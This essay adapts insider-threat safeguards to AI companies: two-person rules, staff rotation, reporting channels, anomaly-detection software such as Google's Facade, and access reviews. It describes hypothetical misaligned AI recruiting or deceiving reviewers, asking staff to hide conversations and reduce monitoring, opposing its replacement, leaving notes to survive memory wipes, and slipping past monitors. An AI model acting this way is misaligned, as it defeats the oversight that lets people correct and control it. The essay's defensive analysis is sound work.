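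A second agent would also have needed some independence from the FBI's interests. The committee's final report was *Everything Secret Degenerates: The FBI's Use of Murderers as Informants* (2004). According to CBS News, the committee found evidence that senior officials knew about efforts to recruit Flemmi's brother, also a gangster. An agent whose superiors valued such informants might have hesitated to report a colleague for being too close to one.

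In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from New York's maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility with tools that staff had supplied. According to the television station WTSP (2016), the state Inspector General found that the prisoners had coaxed help from a civilian employee of the prison's tailor shops and from a veteran guard. The Inspector General called the civilian's conduct willful and criminal, and the guard's actions reckless.

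The civilian, Joyce Mitchell, knowingly helped the prisoners escape. Investigators found that she had a romantic relationship with them, according to BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster. The guard, Gene Palmer, accepted paintings from Matt and also helped the prisoners, but seems not to have known about the escape plan.

Moving Mitchell to another job might have ended the relationship before the prisoners asked for tools, and a colleague working beside her might have noticed it. But the prison wasn't doing the checks it already had, so it might have neglected a rotation schedule too. Associated Press' *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout* lists failures to search employees' bags, careless night counts and poor supervision of civilian staff. Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell undetected, working on the escape, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary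 of dramatic prison break* (2016).

BTPM reported that the Inspector General found another improper relationship between a prisoner and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. Surprise inspections at four state prisons then found officers asleep on duty and basement doors unlocked. Jobs that put staff in daily contact with prisoners seem to repeatedly create the opportunity for such relationships, regardless of who holds them.

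The comparison with AI oversight is limited. A prisoner can talk to only a few members of staff at a time, while copies of one AI can talk to all staff at once. Mitchell also did not need a prisoner's advice to know that bringing in tools was wrong, whereas reviewers often rely on an AI to explain the actions they are judging. However, an AI company can erase a model's memory or switch to a different model, and a prison has no comparable power over prisoners.

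### Are two people really independent?

Two-person rules, which many people associate with nuclear weapons, are much older. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, traces them to at least 1855, when a British railway company shipped gold to France in safes with two locks and kept the keys apart. A thief still stole the gold, after an employee gave him a wax impression of one key and he found the other in an unlocked cupboard and copied it.

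Modern two-person rules require each person to be qualified as well as present. The US Air Force requires everyone who works on nuclear weapons in a two-person area to be certified as reliable, know the task and be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act quickly. By the same logic, a second approver in AI oversight who cannot understand the code provides almost no protection.

The rule also has a hidden assumption, which is that recruiting one person does not make it easier to recruit the other. Suppose an AI has a 0.01 probability of recruiting each of two approvers. If the two are independent, the probability that it recruits both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If their chances have a correlation r, then:

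probability of recruiting both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.0031, which is 31 times the figure for independent approvers.

| Correlation | Probability of recruiting both | Chance of recruiting the second, given the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% |

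A pair with a correlation of 0.3 is still about three times as safe as one person working alone. It would be a mistake to treat the pair as a hundred times as safe and give the AI more freedom as a result.

Friendship, a shared grievance or a common threat can compromise both people required for an action. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport, each of two guards knew only part of the vault's combination. An employee identified the guards to the robbers, who threatened both at once. Robbers also coerced two officials of the Northern Bank in 2004. Insiders may also recruit each other. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved a conspiracy of insiders. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat and none said the same of a group.

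A shared AI adviser could easily produce a correlation of 0.3. Suppose there is a 3.3% chance that the AI is trying to recruit its users, and that if it is, it has about a 31% chance of succeeding with each user, independently of the others. The chance that it recruits any given reviewer is then about 1%, and the chance that it recruits both members of a pair is about 0.3%. A third reviewer who uses the same AI lowers the chance that everyone is recruited only to about 0.1%. If the three reviewers each had a 1% risk independent of the others, that chance would be one in a million.

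Even without recruitment, reviewers who take the same advice might make the same mistakes. The experimental results are more encouraging than the calculation. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer with or without help from an AI. Help during the task raised their average accuracy from 68% to 76%, and their remaining errors were less alike, with a score for shared errors falling from 47 to 26. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people accepted some of an AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

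But neither experiment tested a deceptive AI. Honest advice can make people's errors less alike by correcting mistakes that many of them would otherwise make. A misaligned AI could give good advice on routine cases but give both reviewers the same false account of a critical one.

Replacing the second person with more AI systems has the same weakness. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel of 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. The panel looks most certain when it is unanimous, but all 14 can be wrong together. This happens about once in 20 million cases if their errors are independent, about once in 2,000 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 if the correlation is 0.5.

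### When extra guards make a site less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against adding more and more people as a safeguard in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He gives three ways that extra protection can backfire, in long extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

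An extra guard may be the one who attacks. Similarly, an extra engine on an airliner can keep it flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. A single fault that disables everything at once is called a common-mode error, and Boeing considered such errors in deciding to give its 777 two engines. Bunn and Sagan describe how Indian officials posted more security staff at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's home in 1984 to stop outside attackers. Two of her own guards, a long-standing favorite and a newcomer, then conspired to kill her.

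Social shirking means taking less care because you expect someone else to do the job. Two reviewers may each approve an AI's action after a quick look, trusting the other to check it properly. The second reviewer to sign is especially prone to this, because a colleague has already approved the action.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan argues that this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made its rocket boosters first wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold affected both. An AI company could make a similar mistake by letting its agents take more dangerous actions because two people approve each one.

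Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that larger forces also have advantages. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably could not. Bunn also showed that Sagan's figures for shirking depend heavily on how each guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall as the force grows. Sagan subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six was useless. When Bunn instead reduced effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force's total effectiveness rose substantially as guards were added, then declined slowly.

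Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong these effects are, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot show how real guards behave. An AI company could get better evidence by occasionally adding a harmful request to its review queue, contained so that it could do no damage, and recording how often pairs and single reviewers caught it.

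### Adapting the two-person rule to AI

The most important change is to keep the two approvers from relying on the same AI. One could use a model from a different developer, and the other could use no AI at all. Models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes, but they are less likely to pursue the same plan.

Each approver should also record a judgment before seeing a colleague's answer or an AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person, with one in which the person and the AI judge the case separately and a person approves the final choice. Separate judgments were more accurate in almost all the practical applications with trained decision-makers, such as dermatologists. People were not good enough at telling correct from incorrect advice, and overall they used the advice too little. Separation also helps security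 because the AI cannot shape a person's first impression.

Random pairing makes it harder for two accomplices to work together. Suppose that any two of ten people can approve a critical action and that an AI has an independent 1% chance of recruiting each. The chance that it recruits at least two of them is about 0.4%, some 40 times the 0.01% chance that it recruits both members of one fixed pair. If the accomplices can arrange to handle the same request, the company is less safe with the larger group than with the fixed pair. If software outside the AI's control draws two names after the request arrives, the chance that both are accomplices is again 0.01%. In every other draw, at least one person whom the AI had not recruited would see the request.

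Changing partners in two-person teams may also reduce complacency, and according to Pedersen, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends it for that reason. The company must also check that the approvers are real and separate people, since the agent that failed to persuade a software maintainer had invented people to vouch for its code.

A two-person rule should cover only a short list of actions. AI agents may take thousands of steps a day, and asking two people to approve them all would encourage the careless signing that Sagan describes.

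### Adapting rotation to AI

Rotation needs a larger change, because moving a person achieves little if the successor works with the same model and its memory is intact. That memory could give the model an advantage over the successor, since it may include how the team works, which arguments persuaded the last reviewer and which exceptions nobody questions.

The company could therefore clear the model's memory whenever the reviewer changes, after saving a copy for investigators. This erases what the model has stored about people but not its goals, which come from training. Clearing the memory may also fail if the model has left notes elsewhere, as one agent did on GitHub in the AISI incident. The company could break more of the connection by moving the reviewer to a different model and giving the next reviewer a fresh copy of the old one. The first reviewer should also lose access to the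 old model, or the relationship could continue, as Connolly's did with Bulger.

If the AI writes the handover summary, it can determine what the successor notices. The successor should instead begin with the original records, especially any alerts that the predecessor dismissed and any standing permissions.

How often to rotate staff depends on how quickly an AI can recruit someone, which nobody knows. Frequent rotation also exposes more people to the AI, a drawback that the bribery games did not measure. Suppose that 1 in 100 reviewers would eventually agree to help. One reviewer who stays for six years gives the AI a 1% chance of finding such a person. Twelve reviewers who each stay for six months give it an 11% chance, if six months is long enough to recruit them. If recruitment takes a year, six-month postings reduce the chance to zero.

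The evidence is mixed on how quickly an AI can influence someone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a seven-minute conversation could persuade people to sign a petition, but Blake Lemoine talked to LaMDA for months before he acted on its behalf. Rotation is probably more useful against attachment and slowly growing obligations than against deception, which may work on the first day.

A rotation schedule also has to be compulsory. Bunn and Sagan note that Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, knew how to avoid transfers that would have required a polygraph test. Transfers can also hide problems as well as reveal them. Soldiers call it "packaged for export" when a poor performer gets a good review so that another unit will take them. Records of security concerns should therefore follow an employee to the next post, along with any evidence that cleared the employee.

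### The loss of expertise

Rotation's biggest drawback may be the loss of knowledge that staff have built up in a job. Abbink lists as drawbacks the time officials need to settle into a new job, the extra training, and the higher salaries that more versatile staff would command. In AI oversight, losing experience with a particular model could also weaken security, because someone who has worked with it for a year may recognize an uncharacteristic answer that a newcomer, with no basis for comparison, might miss.

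Rotating reviewers conflicts with the two-person rule because new reviewers have less experience with the system, and the rule needs two people who can both recognize a harmful action. Staggering the moves would help. If each reviewer stays with a system for a year and the two members of a team change six months apart, one of them will always have at least six months' experience. If the company pairs reviewers at random, it would have to draw one from the experienced group and one from the newer group, which would make the pairings slightly more predictable.

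Some specialists will be too rare to rotate. A company with only three people who understand a particular monitoring system can't send one of them to another team every year. It could let them keep advising on that system while other people approve critical actions, and still require them to take two weeks' leave. Most companies could sensibly start with compulsory leave, because it costs little and shows whether anyone else can do the job.

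## Reporting unusual behavior by colleagues and by AI models

Someone covering for a reviewer on compulsory leave may discover that the reviewer dismissed the same alert every morning for months. The discovery helps only if they report it to someone who can act on it. Insider-threat programs get such warnings from people who notice something odd and from software that monitors computers. An AI company would also need its staff to report odd behavior by the AI.

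### Where reports get lost

A successful report goes through five steps:

1. Someone notices a sign, such as a colleague taking secret documents home.
2. That person files a report with a supervisor or the security team.
3. A team assesses the report alongside whatever else the organization knows.
4. Someone acts, by offering help, limiting the colleague's access or closing the case.
5. The person who filed the report learns the outcome.

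Losses compound from step to step, so if each of the first four steps works 80% of the time, only about 41% of signs (0.8^4) lead to a sensible response.

Coworkers can see signs of a security threat without recognizing them. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) describes how colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a spy in the US Navy, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified material home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. The supervisor of Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, caught him lying and noticed how many top-secret documents he requested. The supervisor considered him a bad employee but not a security problem, until a coworker reported seeing him leave the building with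 a package of top-secret material.

Even when someone in authority knows about a problem, the people who assess security risks may never hear of it. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked whether serious events the US Defense Department already had on file, such as arrests and positive drug tests, also appeared in the department's personnel-security database. Between 65% and 99% did not, depending on the type of event and how strictly the records were matched. Positive drug tests were among the events most often missing, at 91% to 98%, although the results go directly to commanders, who must report them.

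The study could not establish whether commanders had dealt with these problems themselves, or whether the missing reports led to any harm. But it shows that telling a manager is very different from telling the security team. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest sending such records to the security database automatically. An AI company could do the same with alerts about its models, so that managers don't have to decide whether to pass them on.

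Assessment fails when the team lacks relevant information. Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had a record of violence and psychiatric problems in police files. Shaw and Sellers report in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* that neither his employer nor the organization responsible for his clearance had obtained those files. Organizations can also respond inadequately to what they know. After Chelsea Manning had a violent episode, the Army took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to classified systems.

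The last step affects whether people report again, because someone who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody read their first report.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed security officials and managers at 20 government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and coworkers. Loyalty was one reason people did not report colleagues, and one manager explained that people who train and work as a team stick together. People also feared that they would harm a colleague's career or suffer for speaking up. Shaw and Sellers add that coworkers may stay silent because they believe management favors the person they are worried about.

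Doubt was at least as important. Participants said they would report a serious breach, but they did not see why a colleague's drinking or debts should concern the security office, and they found the official rules too vague to help. When unsure, they gave the colleague the benefit of the doubt.

Each witness may also assume that somebody else will report. If five people notice the same thing and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 83%. If each person relies on the others and becomes only 5% likely to report, that chance drops to 23%.

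Focus groups are a poor guide to what people do. For *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent three LinkedIn messages to 300 employees of one company. The messages were based on ones that real adversaries had used, and became steadily more explicit. At most 39% of the employees reported them. Loyalty to a colleague can't explain why most didn't, because reporting the recruiter wouldn't have put a friend's career at risk.

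Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) used interviews from 16 financial-services organizations to study attitudes to reporting coworkers, and noted that there is little evidence that reporting schemes work. Davison (2024) summarized the research for a water-industry security group and wrote that employees do want to report worrying behavior, "but not at their own expense."

### What gets people to report

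The usual advice addresses these causes. An organization should say exactly what to report and to whom, explain what happens after a report, and make each person feel responsible for reporting. It should also protect people who report, avoid treating every report as an accusation, and present reporting as a way to get help for a colleague. Experts interviewed for a PERSEREC (2019) study recommended clearer policy, training with realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers.

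Some of those experts also wanted to hold staff accountable for failing to report. This could discourage staff from leaving reports to others, but it could also backfire, because an employee who has already waited a month would have a reason never to report. An AI company might do better to accept late reports without penalty, at least from people whose only fault was the delay.

The account of Jeffrey Carney, another convicted spy, supports presenting a report as a way to help a colleague. He said from prison that he wished someone had told a supervisor he was struggling, and that this would have stopped him "at least for a while." He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, so his account is weak evidence, but it may persuade someone who thinks reporting a friend is a betrayal.

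Practice is the remedy with the best evidence. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024) describes a trial with 72 MITRE employees. All of them read slides about how spies draw out information in conversation. Half then practiced for about five weeks on nine messages, some suspicious and some harmless, and received feedback on their responses. For the next 12 months, the researchers sent test messages to both groups, who thought the study was over.

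| Training | Malicious messages reported | Harmless messages reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides only | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Slides and practice | 54.7% | 18.2% |

The researchers concluded that practice also made people better at telling malicious messages from harmless ones, but this does not mean that each report is more reliable. If staff received equal numbers of both, 75% of the practiced group's reports would concern malicious messages, compared with 78% of the other group's. The main benefit of practice is that fewer real approaches go unreported, which is probably worth some extra false alarms.

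The trial was small, and its participants were volunteers at an organization that does national-security work. The group that practiced also spent more time thinking about the subject, which may explain part of the difference. Still, it is impressive that five weeks of light practice had an effect that lasted a year.

AI companies' staff training seems to rely more on warnings. In October 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transit, and that it often repeats this advice on Slack. Trainers also tell a story about a US diplomat in Russia. In the story, spies sent a blond woman to his hotel room with Champagne, then a redheaded woman when he declined, and then a young man. Mint did not give similar details about the warnings at Anthropic and Google.

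The diplomat story illustrates how recruiters may keep changing their approach until something works. An AI could do the same. But a warning about strangers in hotels won't prepare an employee for an improper request from the AI assistant they use at work. The company could run practice exercises like MITRE's with its own AI as the sender, and measure whether reporting improves.

### The critical path

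Staff also need to know which signs matter. Shaw and Sellers studied past cases of espionage, sabotage, leaks and workplace violence, and found a common sequence that they call the critical path. A person has a predisposition to cause trouble, comes under stress, and starts behaving in ways that worry others. The organization then responds badly. The risk grows as these factors accumulate, but a good response at any point can interrupt the sequence.

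| Element | Examples | Finding from past cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predisposition | Alcohol abuse, earlier rule-breaking, ties to a hostile group | 20 of 24 convicted US spies had difficulties with alcohol |
| Stress | Bereavement, debt, a poor performance review | 92% of insiders in one study had a bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government |
| Concerning behavior | Absences, arguments, security violations | 80% of offenders in one study had already come to their organization's attention |
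| Poor response | Ignoring the problem, humiliating the person, sudden dismissal | Dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical information systems |

The last element is the most distinctive part of the model because it makes the organization partly responsible for the risk. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said he was motivated by the way security staff had humiliated him when they removed him.

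Like the evidence on debt among convicted spies, these figures leave out everyone who did no harm. If 70% of loyal employees also had a bad experience at work over the same period, an employee who had one would be only slightly more likely than average to be a threat. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict insider acts is "not well established," and that very few people with these characteristics cause harm. They recommend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to the security team's attention.

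They also write that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That assumption would be dangerous in a program meant to stop AI from recruiting staff. An employee with no debts or grievances could still believe a false account from a trusted AI assistant and approve something harmful. Coworkers who look only for troubled colleagues would miss this person.

If an employee reports that an AI approached them and the company treats them as a suspect, the next employee may confide in the AI instead of reporting it.

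### How software looks for unusual behavior

Monitoring software doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. One of the best-documented examples is Facade, which Google has used to look for insider threats since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Facade*.

Facade uses records of who opened which documents, data tables and internal websites, but not the contents of the documents. It also uses each employee's type of job, time at the company, and the people who share their meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. It represents a document by the people who have opened it before, so it can assess a new file without any information about its subject.

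The system has to learn what is normal without many examples of real attacks. It therefore makes artificial ones by mixing up real records. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales forecast, the software creates two false events in which Bob opens the design and Alice opens the forecast. A neural network learns to give real events low scores and mixed-up events high ones. In theory, this ranks events by a ratio called lift:

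lift = P(action given the employee's context) / P(action)

An event is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose a chip design accounts for 1 in 10,000 document views across the company, 1 in 100 among its own engineers and 1 in a million among sales staff. An engineer who opens it has a lift of 100, and a salesperson has a lift of 0.01. Opening a rarely viewed file is therefore suspicious only if that particular person would be unlikely to open it.

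Facade then combines each person's unusual actions over a week, counting similar ones only once, and ranks employees for human analysts to examine. Google tested it with 15 employees who volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information, including AI research and model weights, outside their normal work. If analysts had done ten investigations a day, they would have found three or four of the 15.

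Facade's false-alarm rate was below 0.01% of the workforce per day. Google's size makes such a low rate necessary. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.1% on ten million daily events would produce 10,000 alerts a day. Even at Facade's rate, most investigations concern innocent people, as the base-rate problem in vetting would suggest. Ten investigations a day for two weeks make 140, and at most four of these would have found an attacker, even if analysts recognized every attacker they examined.

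Facade can't detect harmful actions that look like someone's everyday work, which limits its value against a reviewer who approves the wrong request or an engineer who misuses files the job requires. A limitation that matters more for AI comes from how the software reduces false alarms. It discards an unusual event if several people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a business reason. This assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. An AI that persuaded half a team to open the same restricted files could make the behavior look normal.

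A different experiment led MITRE to a more pessimistic conclusion, that looking for anomalies did not help detect insider risk. For *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), 150 employees searched for internal information and sent it out of the company's network. Some were told to act as if this were part of their job, and others as if they were helping a competitor. Sensors recorded their email, file use, printing, web browsing, clipboards and other activity.

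The two results are compatible. Google's volunteers went looking for information outside their usual work, so their actions were unusual. MITRE's participants did nearly the same task with different intentions, and unusual behavior is weak evidence of intentions.

Companies now use AI models to assess alerts as well. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company with three insiders. Among models whose final verdicts were equally accurate, some flagged roughly 100 times as much innocent behavior as others at the first stage. In one scenario, an attacker telephoned an employee and then logged in to that employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the victim. If an AI deceived an employee, a company that made the same mistake could punish the employee and leave the AI running.

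Flynt found that requiring two separate signs before raising an alarm excluded a careless employee whose only sign was a password left in a code description. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a system of decoys that catches insiders who interact with them. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations against innocent staff if nothing else changes, but that advantage can disappear once the company adds decoys or monitors for longer to catch as many real insiders as before.

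Facade also does not cover AI agents, because it assesses people by their coworkers and an agent has none. *ADR* (2026) describes a monitor that a company uses to check sessions with AI agents. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or other credentials. Another 17% were real but harmless, mainly caused by the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, many from long and complicated but innocent sessions. That false-alarm rate is manageable for alerts that people review, but the monitor mostly found carelessly exposed credentials, which are much easier to recognize than an attempt to win someone over.

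### Why a conversation is harder to spot than a copied file

When someone copies a file, software can compare the time and destination with that user's normal activity, and an investigator can later establish whether the copying happened. An AI's influence on an employee has no single event to check. It may build up over many ordinary conversations, until the employee trusts the AI slightly too much and approves a request that they had permission to approve.

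Flattery, shared confidences and appeals for help are common in professional networking, which is why spies use them. A filter that flagged them all would overwhelm the security team with harmless office conversation.

The other difficulty is finding a normal pattern for comparison. A system like Facade learns from past records and assumes that nearly all of them are harmless. When Kantchelian and colleagues added a few copies of the simulated attack to those records, the system still worked. With 256 copies or more, it did worse than random guessing. If an AI had been subtly influencing everyone since the company introduced it, the software could learn to treat that influence as normal.

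People have an advantage here because an employee knows whether a request seemed strange and whether the manager had really already agreed to it. The company has to give employees an easy way to report this.

### A contact report for AI models

The government's rules on reporting foreign contacts can cover even a job offer if it looks like an attempt at recruitment, according to *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application*, an article from the law firm Ward & Berry. An AI company could adapt these rules into a model contact report. The version below is a proposal and does not describe any developer's rules.

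Staff talk to AI all day, so the duty to report would have to depend on what the model does. *Personnel Security*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), offers a good precedent in its short list of serious behaviors that require "little or no speculation" to recognize. A similar list for models could have five entries.

| What the model does | Report this | Don't report this |
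| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for secrecy | It asks an employee to hide a conversation from the security team | It points out that a document is confidential |
| Offers a reward | It promises career help in return for a permission | It helps with a job application when asked |
| Makes a threat | It mentions an employee's visa problem alongside a demand | It warns that skipping a test could crash a website |
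| Seeks access | It asks for a colleague's password | It requests a folder through the approved process |
| Seeks advocacy | It urges an employee to oppose its replacement | It answers a researcher's question about AI welfare |

Filing a report should take less than a minute. A button beside the conversation could save the full exchange, the model's version and its permissions. The employee would add only what they did next and whether anything similar had happened before. The report should go to people through a system that the model can't read or edit. The employee should not ask the same model whether the request was suspicious.

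A narrow list of reportable behaviors keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose 5,000 staff each have 50 conversations a day with AI. If 1 in 100,000 conversations includes a listed behavior, the company can expect at most two or three reports a day. If the list is so broad that 1 in 1,000 qualifies, there could be 250, and the team would soon stop reading them carefully. A company could search a sample of old conversations to estimate the number before making reporting compulsory.

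Some requests on the list could be reasonable. A model might urge an employee to speak up about a safety result that really is misleading, as one did in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues. The contact report should record that the model tried to enlist someone, and the complaint about the company should go separately through a channel that protects whistleblowers. Otherwise, managers could use the AI's involvement as an excuse to ignore the evidence.

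### One report from start to finish

Suppose Maya reviews code changes proposed by an AI agent. She recently missed a promotion and has been working late. Her colleague Tom notices that she now approves the agent's changes almost immediately. When he asks about it, she shows him a conversation in which the agent offered to help her build a case for promotion. It then asked her to recommend less monitoring of its work and to keep the conversation from her manager.

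Tom presses the report button with her agreement. A member of the security team replies within a day, saves the records and opens separate cases for Maya and the agent, so that suspicion of one doesn't determine how the team treats the other.

Maya's case begins with a private, non-accusatory conversation. She explains that she thought the agent was being friendly, and that she had stopped checking its work carefully because she was exhausted. The company gives her time off and assigns her a manager who will discuss the promotion honestly. Someone else takes over her approvals for two weeks and rechecks the ones she made recently. Her file records that she cooperated and that the team found no deliberate wrongdoing.

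In the agent's case, investigators first check whether a person secretly instructed it to make the offer, and find no such instruction. They then search its conversations with other staff and find that it offered three more people help before asking them for less monitoring. The company suspends the agent's ability to propose changes, and researchers test copies of the model in similar situations to learn what triggers the behavior. They also examine every change the four employees approved.

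Tom learns that the report was justified and that the company has restricted the agent, but he hears nothing about Maya's private circumstances. If the search had shown that the agent was only playing a part in an approved training exercise, he would have been told so and thanked for reporting it.

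## Reviewing who still needs access

The investigation of Maya's AI agent began only because her colleague Tom noticed something odd and reported it. Even if nobody notices that an AI has recruited an employee, the company can limit the damage by restricting what that employee can do, mainly through regular access reviews.

### Why permissions pile up

Access reviews apply the principle of least privilege, which is that each person should have only the permissions their current tasks require. An engineer who fixes bugs in training software needs to read and change its code, but not to copy the finished model or switch off its monitoring.

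Most people end up with more access than they need. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes this to standing permissions, which last until somebody removes them. Granting a permission is easier than revoking one, especially when people change jobs. People complain the same day if they lack a permission, but they have no reason to complain about a leftover one. An engineer who receives 12 permissions with each new job and gives up only two old ones each time will hold 42 by the fourth job, 30 of them unnecessary. Rotating staff therefore makes the problem worse unless every move includes removing old permissions.

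The paper describes two breaches that leftover permissions made worse. In one, attackers entered a Microsoft account that belonged to an old test system and used the powerful permissions it had accumulated to extend their access. In the other, which affected the companies Retool and Fortress, attackers deceived an employee and then used the excessive permissions on that employee's account to reach several applications and change customer data. The second breach is closer to recruitment by an AI, since the attackers deceived one person and the harm then depended on what that person's account could do.

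### How a review works

A review has four steps:

1. List the permissions. The list should come from the computers and door locks themselves, because a personnel file shows only what people are supposed to have.
2. Ask an accountable owner to justify each one. The owner is the person responsible for the system, such as the head of monitoring, and should name a current task that requires the permission.
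3. Remove the rest, including any permission for which the owner gives no answer.
4. Check that the removal happened. An employee may keep a permission through membership of a forgotten group or a saved password.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, describes similar checks. It sets out five levels of security, the third of which should likely stop criminal groups and insiders. At that level, the company keeps a list of the people allowed into each restricted area of research and regularly compares it with the actual settings of its computers and doors. Removing the access of people who leave the company is a second-level measure.

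The fourth step is slow to do by hand. In *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023), people using a standard Windows tool took an average of 14.47 minutes to check one user's rights to ten folders. At that speed, checking 400 people would take about 96 hours, so a large company needs software to check many people at once.

### Permissions that expire

A yearly review leaves an unneeded permission in place for about six months on average. If permissions instead expire every 30 days unless the owner renews them, the average falls to about 15 days. Expiry also removes permissions when everyone is too busy to act, whereas a missed review leaves them in place.

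Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend going further for administrators by using just-in-time access. An administrator receives a permission for a specific reason, such as a repair request, and the system records its use and removes it after a set period. Administrators do routine work from accounts with few permissions.

Suppose an engineer needs to change the monitoring system for four hours a month. An AI that had recruited the engineer could exploit a standing permission during any of the roughly 720 hours in the month, but a just-in-time permission during only four. The engineer could still wait for a genuine repair or invent a reason for one, but an invented reason leaves a record that somebody can check, and investigators would have far fewer hours to examine.

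### From 400 people to 40

Suppose that 400 people at an AI company have permission to change the system that monitors its models, and that a misaligned AI recruits 1 in 1,000 staff at random. The chance that it recruits at least one person with the permission is about 33% (1 − 0.999^400). If a review finds that only 40 people need the permission and removes it from everyone else, that chance falls to about 4% (1 − 0.999^40).

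Removing access that staff no longer need works even if nobody identifies the people an AI has recruited. In a company with 5,000 staff, the AI still recruits five of them on average, but they are much less likely to be able to switch off the monitoring.

The gain is smaller if the AI can choose its targets. An AI that can read the company's directory might work out who holds the permission and ignore everyone else. If it can approach only 40 people without attracting attention, all 40 will be permission holders, whether the company has 400 holders or 40. The AI might also spend longer on each person in a smaller group and so succeed more often.

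| What the AI does | Expected recruits with the permission, out of 400 holders | Out of 40 holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits 1 in 1,000 staff at random | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Approaches at most 100 holders and recruits 1 in 1,000 of them | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Approaches at most 40 holders and recruits 1 in 1,000 of them | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Approaches every holder, and recruits 5 in 1,000 when there are only 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

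Removing access from people who no longer need it also lets the company give more training and support to those who keep it. If its security team has 400 hours a year for this work, cutting the number of people with the permission from 400 to 40 would give each of them ten hours instead of one.

An AI could also recruit one of the 360 people who lost the permission and have that person ask for it back. New requests therefore need at least as much scrutiny as old permissions, and the two-person rule could apply to requests for access to the monitoring system.

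### The permissions that matter most

Four kinds of permission deserve the strictest reviews at an AI company. The company can often replace each with a narrower one that still lets people work.

| Permission | What makes a leftover one dangerous | A narrower replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The holder can copy the whole model | Let staff use the model without being able to read its weights |
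| Monitoring settings | One change can hide everything that follows | Let many people read the settings and few change them |
| Training data | A small addition can affect every later model | Let staff propose data that somebody else checks |
| Deployment approvals | One signature can release an unsafe model | Give authority over one named release, which then ends |

An earlier RAND report urged AI companies to reduce the number of people authorized to access model weights. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Staff could not write and run code freely inside an enclave, and AI systems would run their research experiments outside it, with limited permissions. A physical limit on the speed of outgoing data would make it harder to steal the weights even if other protections failed, such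 as when an access review misses a permission it should have removed.

The same draft requires the company to hold all outside training data in a separate area until it passes screening, with people reviewing whatever the software flags as suspicious. The permission to release flagged data is easy to overlook in an access review because it sounds clerical, but a recruited insider could use it to let poisoned data into a model.

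Reviewers should also look at each person's permissions together. Someone who can both change training data and approve a release could plant a flaw and then let it through, although neither permission might look alarming on its own.

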